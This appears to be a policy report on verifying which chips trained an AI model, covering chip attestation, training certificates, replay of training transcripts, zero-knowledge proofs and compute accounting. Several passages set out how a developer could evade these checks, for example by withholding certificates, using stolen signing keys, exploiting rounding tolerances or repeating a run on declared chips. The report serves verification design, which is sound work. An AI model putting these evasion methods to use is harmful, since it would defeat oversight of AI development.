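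These differences can be large enough to change the text a model produces. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different chips, even when the model always chooses its most likely next token. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* tested dozens of combinations of hardware and software. In nearly all of them, repeating a run with the same settings gave a bit-for-bit identical result, and the differences between setups were consistent. The paper therefore suggests that these differences could identify the setup that produced an output, which might help to monitor untrusted data centres.

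To use such a fingerprint, an inspector has to know what each type of chip would have produced. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an AI chip's exact matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, so an inspector could find out without owning the chips. However, the fingerprint may not last. Cooper and colleagues want to remove the differences between chips because customers expect the same question to get the same answer, and doing so would also remove the fingerprint.

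A provenance claim is about the chips that trained a model, but an answer carries traces of the chip that ran the model that day, which may be a different type. Moonshot, for example, could train a model on Blackwells and serve it to customers from H200s.

Neither kind of trace can identify an individual chip. Tee and Happel re-identified chips by measuring the hardware directly, but every GB300 with the same seed and software lays out starting weights the same way. K3's weights therefore can't show whether Moonshot started the model on the servers in Thailand or on others of the same type.

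## Can chips sign a record of the training they did?

A model's weights can point to the type of chip that trained it, but not to an individual chip. If each chip had its own secret key, it could sign a record of its work during training, which could also cover the program, the data and the finished weights. Researchers have built this for a single AI chip, but nobody has shown it working across the thousands of chips in a large training run. Even if it worked at that scale, the record's value would depend on whether people trust the chipmaker.

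### What a chip can prove about itself

The basic tool is attestation, a signed statement of what a chip is and what software it has loaded. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who want to check a rented machine before sending it private data. Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from files. Changing a single bit of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

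1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Each time the chip starts, it hashes its software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, as in a location check.
5. The chip signs the number together with the measurements.
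6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurements with the values for approved software.

*GPU Claims*, in Nvidia's technical documentation, lists what a verifier gets back, including an overall pass or fail, the random number, and whether any certificate has expired or been revoked.

Attestation by itself describes a machine at one moment. The operator could wait for the signature and then change the program or the data in memory. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the operator in theory can't read or alter, is meant to prevent this. Training needs one on the general-purpose processor (CPU), which runs the program, and another on the AI chip, which does most of the arithmetic. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia has offered a matching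 mode since the H100, and the two processors encrypt the data they exchange.

### From attestation to a training certificate

The same program can train many different models, so knowing which program a machine loaded doesn't tell an auditor which weights it produced. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the inputs and outputs together. It trains a model as follows.

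1. Someone requests the training run and supplies a random number.
2. A program in the protected virtual machine hashes the training data, the settings and the model's design as it reads them.
3. The AI chip supplies its own signed attestation.
4. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
5. The CPU combines these hashes with a measurement of the virtual machine, and a separate protected program signs the result.

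Anyone with the published weights can hash them and compare the hash with the certificate. If the hardware is secure, a match shows that the run produced these exact weights. Repeating the run might not show this.

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and each stage needs its own certificate. The auditor links the certificates by checking that the final weights from one stage have the same hash as the starting weights of the next. For Kimi K2, there would be one certificate for the main training and others for the later training on examples and graded tasks.

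The developer doesn't have to reveal the data, since the certificate contains only a hash. But the auditor can't learn what the data are from the hash alone, so someone the auditor trusts must have examined the same dataset and published its hash.

Large datasets cause another difficulty. They often stay on a disk outside the protected area, where the operator could alter them during the run, and training programs read them in random order. An ordinary hash would come out differently for each order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

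*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *d*₁ is the first record in the dataset, *h* turns a record and its position into a number, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after dividing by a large prime number *q*. Suppose three records give 7, 12 and 5, and *q* is 101. The product is 420 and the remainder is 16, whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator alters the last record and it now gives 6, the product is 504 and the remainder is 100. Including the position also exposes an operator who supplies a different record from the one the program requested.

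### What the tests showed

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M on a server with an Intel CPU and one H100. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of novels, which took almost seven hours. When the data fit in protected memory, the record added about three seconds. When the program read the data from disk, hashing took 24 minutes, or 5.6% of the total time. For three newer models, with about 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, the record made further training at most 2.27% longer. Producing the signatures took about a second in each case.

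These figures leave out the overhead of the protected environment, because the comparison runs used it too. They also come from a model more than 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K2. Still, hashing probably wouldn't be a serious obstacle for a large run. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens, so K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would need roughly 10,000 hours. Split across 256 machines, that is 40 hours each, and the whole run would take those machines about seven weeks.

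The researchers also checked the protocol's logic with a program called Tamarin and confirmed that an operator who controls the host machine can't forge or replay a certificate. This result assumes that the processors work as described, and the researchers explicitly exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the memory connections or swapping the AI chip.

### Products and platforms

EQTY Lab sells a similar system, Verifiable Compute, which it launched in December 2024 with support from Intel and Nvidia. The company describes it as a hardware-based "notary" that keeps a tamperproof record of all the data and code used in training (AIwire, 2024). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains the method, based on the company's white paper. Keys in the CPU and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start and of a temporary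 key, which then signs whatever data and code the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

EQTY Lab announced in July 2025 that the system also ran on Blackwell chips, and described the overhead as low. Its partner Hedera advertises a 400,000-fold improvement over "conventional cryptographic methods". That number isn't much help to a buyer, because methods that prove a computation by mathematics alone are extremely slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention one that needs about 15 minutes for a single step in training a small image-recognition network. A comparison with ordinary training would be more useful.

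*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that doesn't use the special hardware. It trains models for its users and signs a bill of materials for each one, the kind of document that Aguirre and Millet wanted models to have. Users choose the data and settings but can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. The design allows for a trusted execution environment later, but for now buyers have to trust whoever runs the platform, and developers with their own training methods couldn't use it.

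### Combining thousands of signatures

PAL\*M's tests used one AI chip, and its designers leave training across many machines to future work. Hardware support for larger setups is growing quickly. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's protected mode covered at most one server in the spring of 2025. Intel (2026) lists attestation of multiple H100s or B200s together with the CPU's virtual machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in April, is therefore out of date in saying that the protected mode can't cover work on several chips at once.

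Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs and encrypts the connections between them, according to VentureBeat. It was in production by June 2026 (Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*). The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme lists a talk that month on how Nvidia protects several machines together, including the challenge of attesting dozens of chips and switches as one system. A frontier training run needs more chips than one rack holds. Unemployment Labs thinks 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells trained Kimi K3, which would fill 28 to 42 racks of 72 chips.

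To certify a whole run, someone would have to combine the records from all the machines. This is fairly easy for the data. Each machine calculates the product for its own share of the data, and multiplying these products gives the hash of the full dataset.

The weights are harder to verify because each chip's work depends on numbers it received from others. If one machine sends false corrections, every other machine can still sign an accurate record of its own work, even though the run went wrong. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of the machines and evidence that each ran the approved software throughout, including any that replaced a broken one partway through. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of corrupted machines needs further study.

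Developers might not want to hand over thousands of detailed records, because the records could reveal how they train their models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the records inside protected hardware and publishing only a summary. The summary might state that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without giving the exact amount.

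### Certificates for developers who might cheat

PAL\*M's own software determines what counts as data and what counts as weights. A frontier developer would write its own training program, and could write it to produce a misleading record. Baker and colleagues outline "workload certificates" for this situation, but these exist only in a limited form so far.

Under the proposal, a developer would label each job as training or use, and state where in memory the weights and data will be. The chip would start only with approved system software, which would check these claims against what the program does. During training, for example, the chips should pool corrections to the weights after each batch, so numbers not involved in this step are probably not the weights.

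The checks are necessary because the files that go in and out of a cluster can be misleading. A developer could hide a forbidden model's weights in an output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster so that no dataset enters it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem.

A dishonest developer could also withhold a certificate. It might train one model with approved chips and declared data, show the auditor that certificate, and delete the one from another run. Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in memory that the owner can't change, so if the count is 40 and the developer hands over 39, the auditor knows one is missing. Chips could also slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that the verifier has their certificates. These measures work only on chips that have to run the approved software, and Petrie and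 Aarne point out that today's trusted execution environments don't stop a developer from using other software.

### When some of the chips sign nothing

Suppose a developer trains one model on 1,000 certified chips connected to 1,000 that keep no record. The certified chips sign a record of their type, the program, their half of the data and the final weights. Every item in the record is accurate, but an auditor would conclude that only 1,000 chips had trained the model and would not learn about the other half of the data. The unrecorded chips could be smuggled Blackwells, or they could have processed data that the developer had agreed not to use.

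Baker and colleagues propose that certified chips check one another before they exchange anything. Each chip would present a certificate, signed by the verifier, that it was running the required software, and would refuse to connect to any chip that couldn't do the same. The CPUs need the same check, because an uncertified CPU could give a certified chip instructions that never appear in the record. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip in the final certificate, and the auditor could check the list for added or missing chips.

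One check at the start isn't enough, because the developer could pass it and then plug in a different machine. The chips could prevent this by encrypting their messages with keys that only the two of them hold. They could also repeat the challenge at intervals, or the verifier could install cameras that show signs of tampering.

If the encryption and keys are secure, uncertified chips can't take part in the run directly, but their work can still be brought in as a file. A developer could train a model halfway on undeclared chips, then load it into the certified cluster as the starting point. The certificate would include a hash of those starting weights, so the auditor should ask where they came from. If the developer claims they were random, the auditor can ask for the seed and generate them again. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a certificate too.

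If another model wrote the training text, the same question applies to the chips that ran that model. Mutual checks also can't reveal undeclared chips that train a different model and never connect to the certified ones. The auditor would need compute accounting, which compares all the declared work with what a developer's chips could have done.

### A separate processor for the checks

Companies design AI chips mainly for speed and keep the designs secret. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would therefore put the checks in a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The guarantee processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, compare them with the developer's claims, and sign the result. It could be small and slow enough for outsiders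 to examine, and its design would be public.

Both chips would sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the signing key, so a stolen chip couldn't go on producing certificates. It could also permanently disable the AI chip, but Petrie and Aarne consider this unnecessary for records of past training. For those, inspectors only need to be able to tell afterwards if someone tampered with the enclosure.

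One of the two main ways to add a guarantee processor is to build it into new AI chips, which would give the best security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The older chips would therefore stop being useful for frontier training roughly four to eight years after serious work starts.

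The faster option is to replace the network card, which already handles the traffic between machines. A guarantee processor on the card could monitor the messages in a large training run, and companies other than Nvidia can make the cards. But the processor would have less access to what happens inside the chip, and might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

As of 2025, an early prototype measured a chip's power use, which is much less than the full proposal calls for. Ansari notes that the published work doesn't examine how much a training run would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. Cooling is another problem, because an AI chip gives off far more heat than the few small security modules whose enclosures are certified to the highest standard.

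### Security for customers and security against states

Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. It rates commercial attestation, built on existing chips, as "near-term" and needing only engineering work. Attestation that could withstand a state with physical possession of the chips is in a separate category that still needs research.

Cloud customers and inspectors face different attackers. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly worries about other customers, hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company also wants the protection to work. When a developer signs a training record for an inspector, the developer itself may be the one cheating. It owns the building, can keep the chips for years, and can buy spare ones to practise attacks on.

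Ansari separates potential cheats into three groups. Companies that want to avoid rules or fees will mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can deal with many of these. Well-funded criminal groups could physically attack selected chips. A state could take a chip apart in its specialist laboratories, though doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari thinks the greater danger is that a state might secretly alter a whole production run at the factory.

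Researchers with physical access have already forged attestations on current hardware. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best. One expert told them that researchers had broken the protections of every dedicated security chip they had obtained. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were ten years ago. But makers often can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

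Ansari argues that protection can be imperfect as long as cheating costs companies and criminals more than complying, and a state that tampers with its chips leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors take the same approach, and it seems reasonable for chips too, if inspectors can visit and open some of them.

However, the argument that attacks don't scale is weaker for signatures than for the chips themselves. Someone who has copied one chip's key can sign as many false records as they like. The verifier can limit the damage by accepting no more work from a key than one chip could have done in the same time. With that rule, a developer would need about 2,000 stolen keys to fake the record of a run on 2,000 chips. But if one CPU signs a summary for the whole cluster, and the verifier doesn't check the records behind it, a single stolen key might be enough.

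Petrie and Aarne think that existing technology may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break its own chips. They don't expect it to stop sophisticated attackers with unrestricted access. An American regulator could therefore give some weight to a certificate from a Virginia cloud provider that allows inspections. The same certificate from the alleged DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia, which American inspectors can't visit, would be much weaker evidence.

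### Who signs for the chips?

A training certificate, like the certificate on a sealed parcel of rough diamonds, is only as reliable as the authority that issues it. For Nvidia's hardware, that authority is Nvidia. According to Nvidia's documentation, each device's private keys are stored only on the device, and its certificate traces back to an authority run by the company. For the switches in its racks, Nvidia describes a root key that certifies a key at headquarters, which in turn certifies a key for each factory. The factory's key certifies the devices.

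Anyone who controls the factory's key, or one above it, could certify a key that isn't in any chip. They could then use that key to make an ordinary computer look like a Blackwell. Nvidia also approves the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs them, and publishes the measurements that count as correct. Intel's verification service relies on Nvidia's to check the evidence from the AI chip, so using it doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia.

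An American export-control agency may accept Nvidia's certification despite the company's conflict of interest. China's government has much more reason to object, because the US government could order Nvidia to certify false records, approve altered firmware or revoke the certificates of Chinese data centres. There is no evidence that it has done any of this, but China can't base an arms-control agreement on the assumption that it never will.

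American officials would also distrust records signed by Chinese chips. If Meituan wanted to prove that it trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, a Chinese manufacturer would have to vouch for them, and that manufacturer has to obey Beijing. Baker and colleagues note that Huawei is among the companies that have introduced or planned protected modes for their AI chips, so the technology isn't limited to American suppliers.

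They suggest several ways to reduce dependence on the maker. The verifier could revoke the maker's authority to approve software and install its own. The two sides could work out the correct measurements together. Inspectors could also pick chips at random, take them apart layer by layer under a microscope and compare them with the published design. This would require Nvidia to disclose closely guarded designs, at least for the security parts of the chip.

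Guarantee processors would make this easier because their designs would be public from the start. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three of them from different manufacturers and accepting a result when two agree, so that one dishonest supplier could not decide the outcome. An American and a Chinese supplier would be obvious choices, but both governments would have to trust the third.

Software updates may be the hardest point to agree on. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update about every three months, and block the AI chip if they don't get one. Regular updates would fix security flaws, but whoever approves them could shut down another country's data centres by withholding approval. The proposal would allow this power to be shared, for example by requiring a group of states to agree. Ansari expects many countries to resist any remote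 control over their chips, and points out that nuclear inspectors have no power to switch off a reactor.

A state that rejects all of these signers would need evidence that doesn't depend on keys in the chips. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes an early example, a signed training record that relies on repeating some of the training steps. The method made a test run of a model with about 2 billion parameters take at most 19% longer.

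## Can a training record be checked without trusting the chips?

A verifier who doesn't trust the keys inside a chip can check a training record by repeating part of the training. The developer keeps a detailed record of the run, and the verifier re-runs a few randomly chosen parts and checks that the results match the record. This can give good evidence that particular code and data produced a model's weights, but usually little evidence of which chips were used.

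### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the record a training transcript. It has three parts:

- the code and settings, including the random seed;
- the training data, in the order the model saw them;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, along with the running averages the program uses to size its next adjustments.

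Re-running the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier takes a sample.

1. The developer hands over a hash of the transcript, which fixes its contents.
2. The verifier picks segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, *W*ᵢ, and trains on the recorded data for *k* rounds of adjustment.
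4. The verifier compares the result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint the developer saved, *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, and accepts the segment if

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and *ε* is a small allowance for rounding. The developer must commit to the transcript before learning which segments the verifier will choose. *OVIG* (2026), a design for people who pay someone else to train their model, also requires the provider to commit first, and the provider gets paid only if every sampled segment passes.

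If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance, however long the run was. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single altered segment, which matters when looking for a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger), because a few data points can create one. But in a dispute about chips, the false part of the record would usually be large.

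Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for checking but requires more storage. Kimi K2's main training took about 230,000 rounds. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 rounds, checking 300 segments would cover 13% of the run, which would take a lot of computation. Saving one every round would cut that share to 0.13%, but at two bytes per weight the checkpoints would fill about 480,000 terabytes.

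### From proof-of-learning to snapshots on chips

The idea comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was meant to help settle disputes over stolen models and check work done by untrusted machines. Someone who steals a model has the final weights but no record of the training that produced them. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a believable record would take at least as much work as training honestly.

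Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forged records that could pass the check, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported more weaknesses. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) grouped the forgeries by method, for example by whether the forger starts from false data or invented weights, and proposed stronger checks.

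Shavit adapted the method to international agreements, where the problem is harder because a developer that has broken a rule holds the true transcript as well as the final weights, and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training on a convincing false transcript. Shavit's scheme therefore adds evidence from the chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the part of the weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The developer later has to produce a transcript that leads to those exact weights. The timing has to be unpredictable, or the developer could load a different model just before each snapshot.

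Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and each takes a snapshot about every ten days. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. A run fifty times larger would require inspecting only 60 chips a year, because more of the chips would hold evidence of it.

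This scheme still relies on chip security, though Shavit thinks an attack on the firmware would usually leave physical damage that an inspector could find.

Two further rules would make a false transcript harder to write. The developer would have to generate the starting weights from a short seed. Otherwise it could claim that any snapshot was the random starting point of a new model. It would also have to commit to its data and settings before training, when nobody knows what the weights will be when a snapshot is taken. Committing to data in advance works less well when a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those data don't exist before training.

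Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. Baker and colleagues later suggested more constraints, such as a data order that the verifier can confirm is random. They also suggested running tests that take little compute on every segment, alongside the full replay of a few. One such test uses the fact that a model briefly performs better on text it has just been trained on. According to Liu and Sharma, this test can't reliably detect extra data that the developer left out of the record.

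### Why the same code gives different numbers

An honest replay on a different type of chip rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips round differently, which can also change a model's answers. *Hawkeye* gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and two copies of 0.001, which should total 0.002. Nvidia's A100 gets 0.0020, while its L40S gets 0. The A100's generation, Ampere, adds products in two groups of eight, whereas the Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once, keeping one more binary digit.

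Results also differ between chips because some round once when they multiply and add, while others round after each operation (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them. Results can even vary on a single chip if the software lets parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish.

A verifier can allow for these differences with the tolerance *ε*, but a dishonest developer can exploit it. Suppose honest replays differ by up to 1 unit per segment and the verifier accepts differences of up to 2. Honest errors point in random directions and partly cancel out, but a developer who adds 1 unit in the same direction in each of 2,300 segments moves the model by 2,300 units without failing a check.

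A checker needs no tolerance if every chip gives the same answer. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. Their software fixes the order of every sum. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 rounds, so anyone can replay any of the roughly 85,000 rounds on a home computer and compare the result bit for bit. They hope volunteers will eventually cover the whole run, which would expose even a single altered round. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same chips.

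The other way is to leave the training software unchanged and imitate the original chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, as *Hawkeye* does for matrix multiplication. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) went further and reproduced, bit for bit, the calculations four types of Nvidia chip make when a 4-billion-parameter model processes text. The verifier has to know the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided, and how many requests the chip handled at once.

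Only the imitation method preserves evidence about hardware. OPEN-1B's weights would be the same whether Gensyn had used H100s, Blackwells or laptops. If a verifier could reproduce a developer's checkpoints only by imitating a Blackwell, the developer's claim to have used Hoppers would be hard to believe. The developer could try to hide this by making its Blackwells round like Hoppers, but that would probably slow them down a lot, as fixing the order of sums did for Gensyn. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on whatever the verifier needs to check.

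Nobody has yet shown that this works for training. Cankaya tested only finished models. Training also requires further calculations and the pooling of results between chips, and both can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Frontier developers already prefer software that avoids this unpredictability, so the obstacle may not be permanent.

Rounding also can't distinguish very similar chips. The method in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) identified the type of chip running a model with 84% to 100% accuracy when given full access to the model, but couldn't tell two closely related Nvidia chips apart.

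### Checking the work as it happens

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* avoids storing thousands of checkpoints by replaying rounds of training during the run. After every round, a program on the developer's machine records a hash of the data and a short summary of the weights, and it immediately repeats a random 1% of rounds. The program makes the summary by multiplying each table of weights by a much smaller fixed table. A secret change would have to affect many weights to leave the summary intact, which makes a replay more likely to catch it.

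Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Besides taking extra time, it increased memory use by up to 11%. It caught nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to corrupt a model. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its summary, but couldn't make a useful change without damaging the model.

The weak point is the recording program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for their main purpose, checking the claims in research papers, but a state could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

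*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI chips as untrusted and relies on a protected general-purpose processor instead. The method is meant to confirm that a developer added the random noise that stops a model from revealing individual people's records. The processor keeps the weights and adds the noise, while the AI chips do the heavy arithmetic. The processor then repeats a random sample of that arithmetic to check it. On language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same kind of private training without checks. Doing all the training inside the protected processor took eight to nine times as long.

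This could help with the large stock of older chips, such as the A100, that can't sign a record of their own work. The verifier still has to trust Intel or AMD, but not the maker of the AI chip. The system lets some cheating through. Ge and colleagues designed the checks to catch more frequent cheating because, in the attacks they tried, a developer who falsified fewer than 50 rounds gained little or nothing. The system also adds up the small discrepancies it finds, which limits the slow drift that a tolerance would otherwise allow.

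### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. Your friend hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether the balls were swapped. If they were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right in 20 rounds in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

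A developer could use similar but far more complicated mathematics to prove that a program turned one set of weights into the next, without showing anyone the weights, the data or the program. But these proofs take too long to compute. One of the fastest systems needs up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a single input, and training takes millions of such passes. These systems also use exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

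*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the work. The proofs cover the way the chips actually round numbers. The developer publishes hashes of the data, the model's design and the starting weights before training, and of intermediate results during it. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that the results match the published hashes. The developer stores the weights from only the last roughly 100 rounds, which takes 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters.

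Only some of their figures come from tests.

| Item | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Making results exactly repeatable | Tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% extra |
| Hashing intermediate results | Early version | 1.6–3.3% extra |
| Hashing with better software | Projection | 0.5–1.5% extra |
| Total during training, 405 billion parameters | Projection | about 2–10% extra |
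| Time to a deployable proof of concept | Projection | about 36 months |

The total excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Still, even 10% would be far less than an earlier estimate, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The 36-month figure is harder to believe, because the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. One is that requiring repeatable results cuts communication speed by 64% to 89% in a common method of splitting a model across chips.

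The design also doesn't yet cover training on graded tasks, or models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both such models, so a finished version of the current design couldn't settle a dispute about either.

The proofs need one source of hashes outside the developer's control, because a developer that produced all the hashes could publish a consistent set for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the auditor attach a device to the cables between machines to record hashes of the messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for this purpose. The device can't record messages between chips in the same server, but it links the record to a particular set of cables in a particular building.

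### Where a replay can run

Apart from zero-knowledge proofs, which the developer can produce on its own machines, these methods require someone else to handle the weights and data. Gensyn solved this by publishing everything, but few companies would do that with a frontier model.

Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. It could also test the model or search the data for forbidden material without showing either to the verifier.

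Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to trust the cluster's chips, which again raises the question of who made them. But this is a smaller problem than trusting every chip in a data centre, because the two sides could choose a few machines together and guard them.

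*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes running the replay inside a trusted execution environment instead. This protects the developer's secrets without a special building, but both sides then depend on the company that made the processor.

A verifier might avoid Nvidia's hardware altogether by imitating AI chips in software, which could run on ordinary processors from any maker. Cankaya's figures allow a rough estimate of the time this would take. Replaying 300 rounds of Kimi K2's training would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A fast server processor manages around 16 trillion operations a second in practice, and imitating another chip's rounding makes the work at least ten times slower. A thousand processors would therefore need at least four weeks. A government could afford that, but someone would first have to extend the software to cover training.

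### Tying a record to particular chips

A transcript that passes every check still doesn't identify the chips. If the verifier allows for rounding differences, H800s in China and rented Blackwells in Malaysia could produce equally acceptable records. Of the five links, a replay gives strong evidence for output, meaning that this code and data produced these weights. It also shows what the workload was, but it can't establish identity, custody or where the workload ran.

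Signatures from the chips can help link a training record to particular hardware. If a chip signs the hash of a snapshot, and the replay produces the same weights, the verifier can conclude that this chip held part of this model at that point in the run. The replay also makes stolen keys less useful, because a signed hash of invented weights won't match a transcript that passes the replay.

A developer could still train a model on Blackwells and sign the snapshots with keys copied from H800s. The transcript would be real and every signature valid, but the signatures would identify the wrong chips. A verifier might detect this if it could reproduce the weights exactly only by imitating how a Blackwell rounds numbers.

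None of these checks would catch a developer willing to pay for the training twice. The developer could train the model on smuggled chips, use it for months, and then repeat the run on declared ones. The second run would produce real snapshots and signatures and a transcript that passes every replay, and none of these records would show that the first run took place.

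## Can an auditor show that no undeclared chips were used?

A developer could train a model on smuggled chips and then repeat the run on declared ones. To rule this out, an auditor would have to show that the developer had no other chips, or used them only for other work. Even a perfectly accurate record of the declared chips can't show either. The sealed guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose also couldn't rule out training elsewhere. They could confirm only that nobody had trained a model above a certain size on "a particular set" of devices.

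The auditor therefore has to account for all the work the declared chips did and also look for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker.

### Accounting for the declared chips

For compute accounting, an auditor first has to estimate how much work the chips could have done. The number of operations *C* is

*C* = *N* × *S* × *u* × *t*

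where *N* is the number of chips, *S* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve) and *t* is the time in seconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers use this formula to report each customer's total to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, or to an accredited auditor, twice a year. Billing and usage records would support the figures.

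Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, and runs them for 30 days.

| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 100% (peak) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |

An auditor can first use these figures to catch a developer who attributes too much computation to its declared chips. If the developer says these chips trained a model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations, they would have had to run at 77% of peak speed all month. Baker and colleagues put common utilisation in training at around 50%, so the developer probably used other chips too. As with a mine's output, the auditor also has to add up every customer's claims, because a data centre could otherwise count the same chip-hours towards several models.

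It is harder to catch a developer who understates its chips' utilisation. Suppose it declares a run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and says its chips achieved 35% utilisation. If they achieved 45%, they could have done 2.6 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, about four fifths of what DeepSeek-V3's training took. The uncertainty about utilisation can be much wider than in this example, since Baker and colleagues report figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

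Three proposed ways to narrow the gap use sensors outside the chips, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the chips' own counters.

1. Assume efficient work. The auditor calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would take at the best utilisation anyone could realistically achieve, and treats the remaining hours as unexplained.
2. Measure electricity. The auditor estimates the number of operations from the power the chips drew, and limits how many calculations the developer may repeat. (Training programs often redo a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result.)
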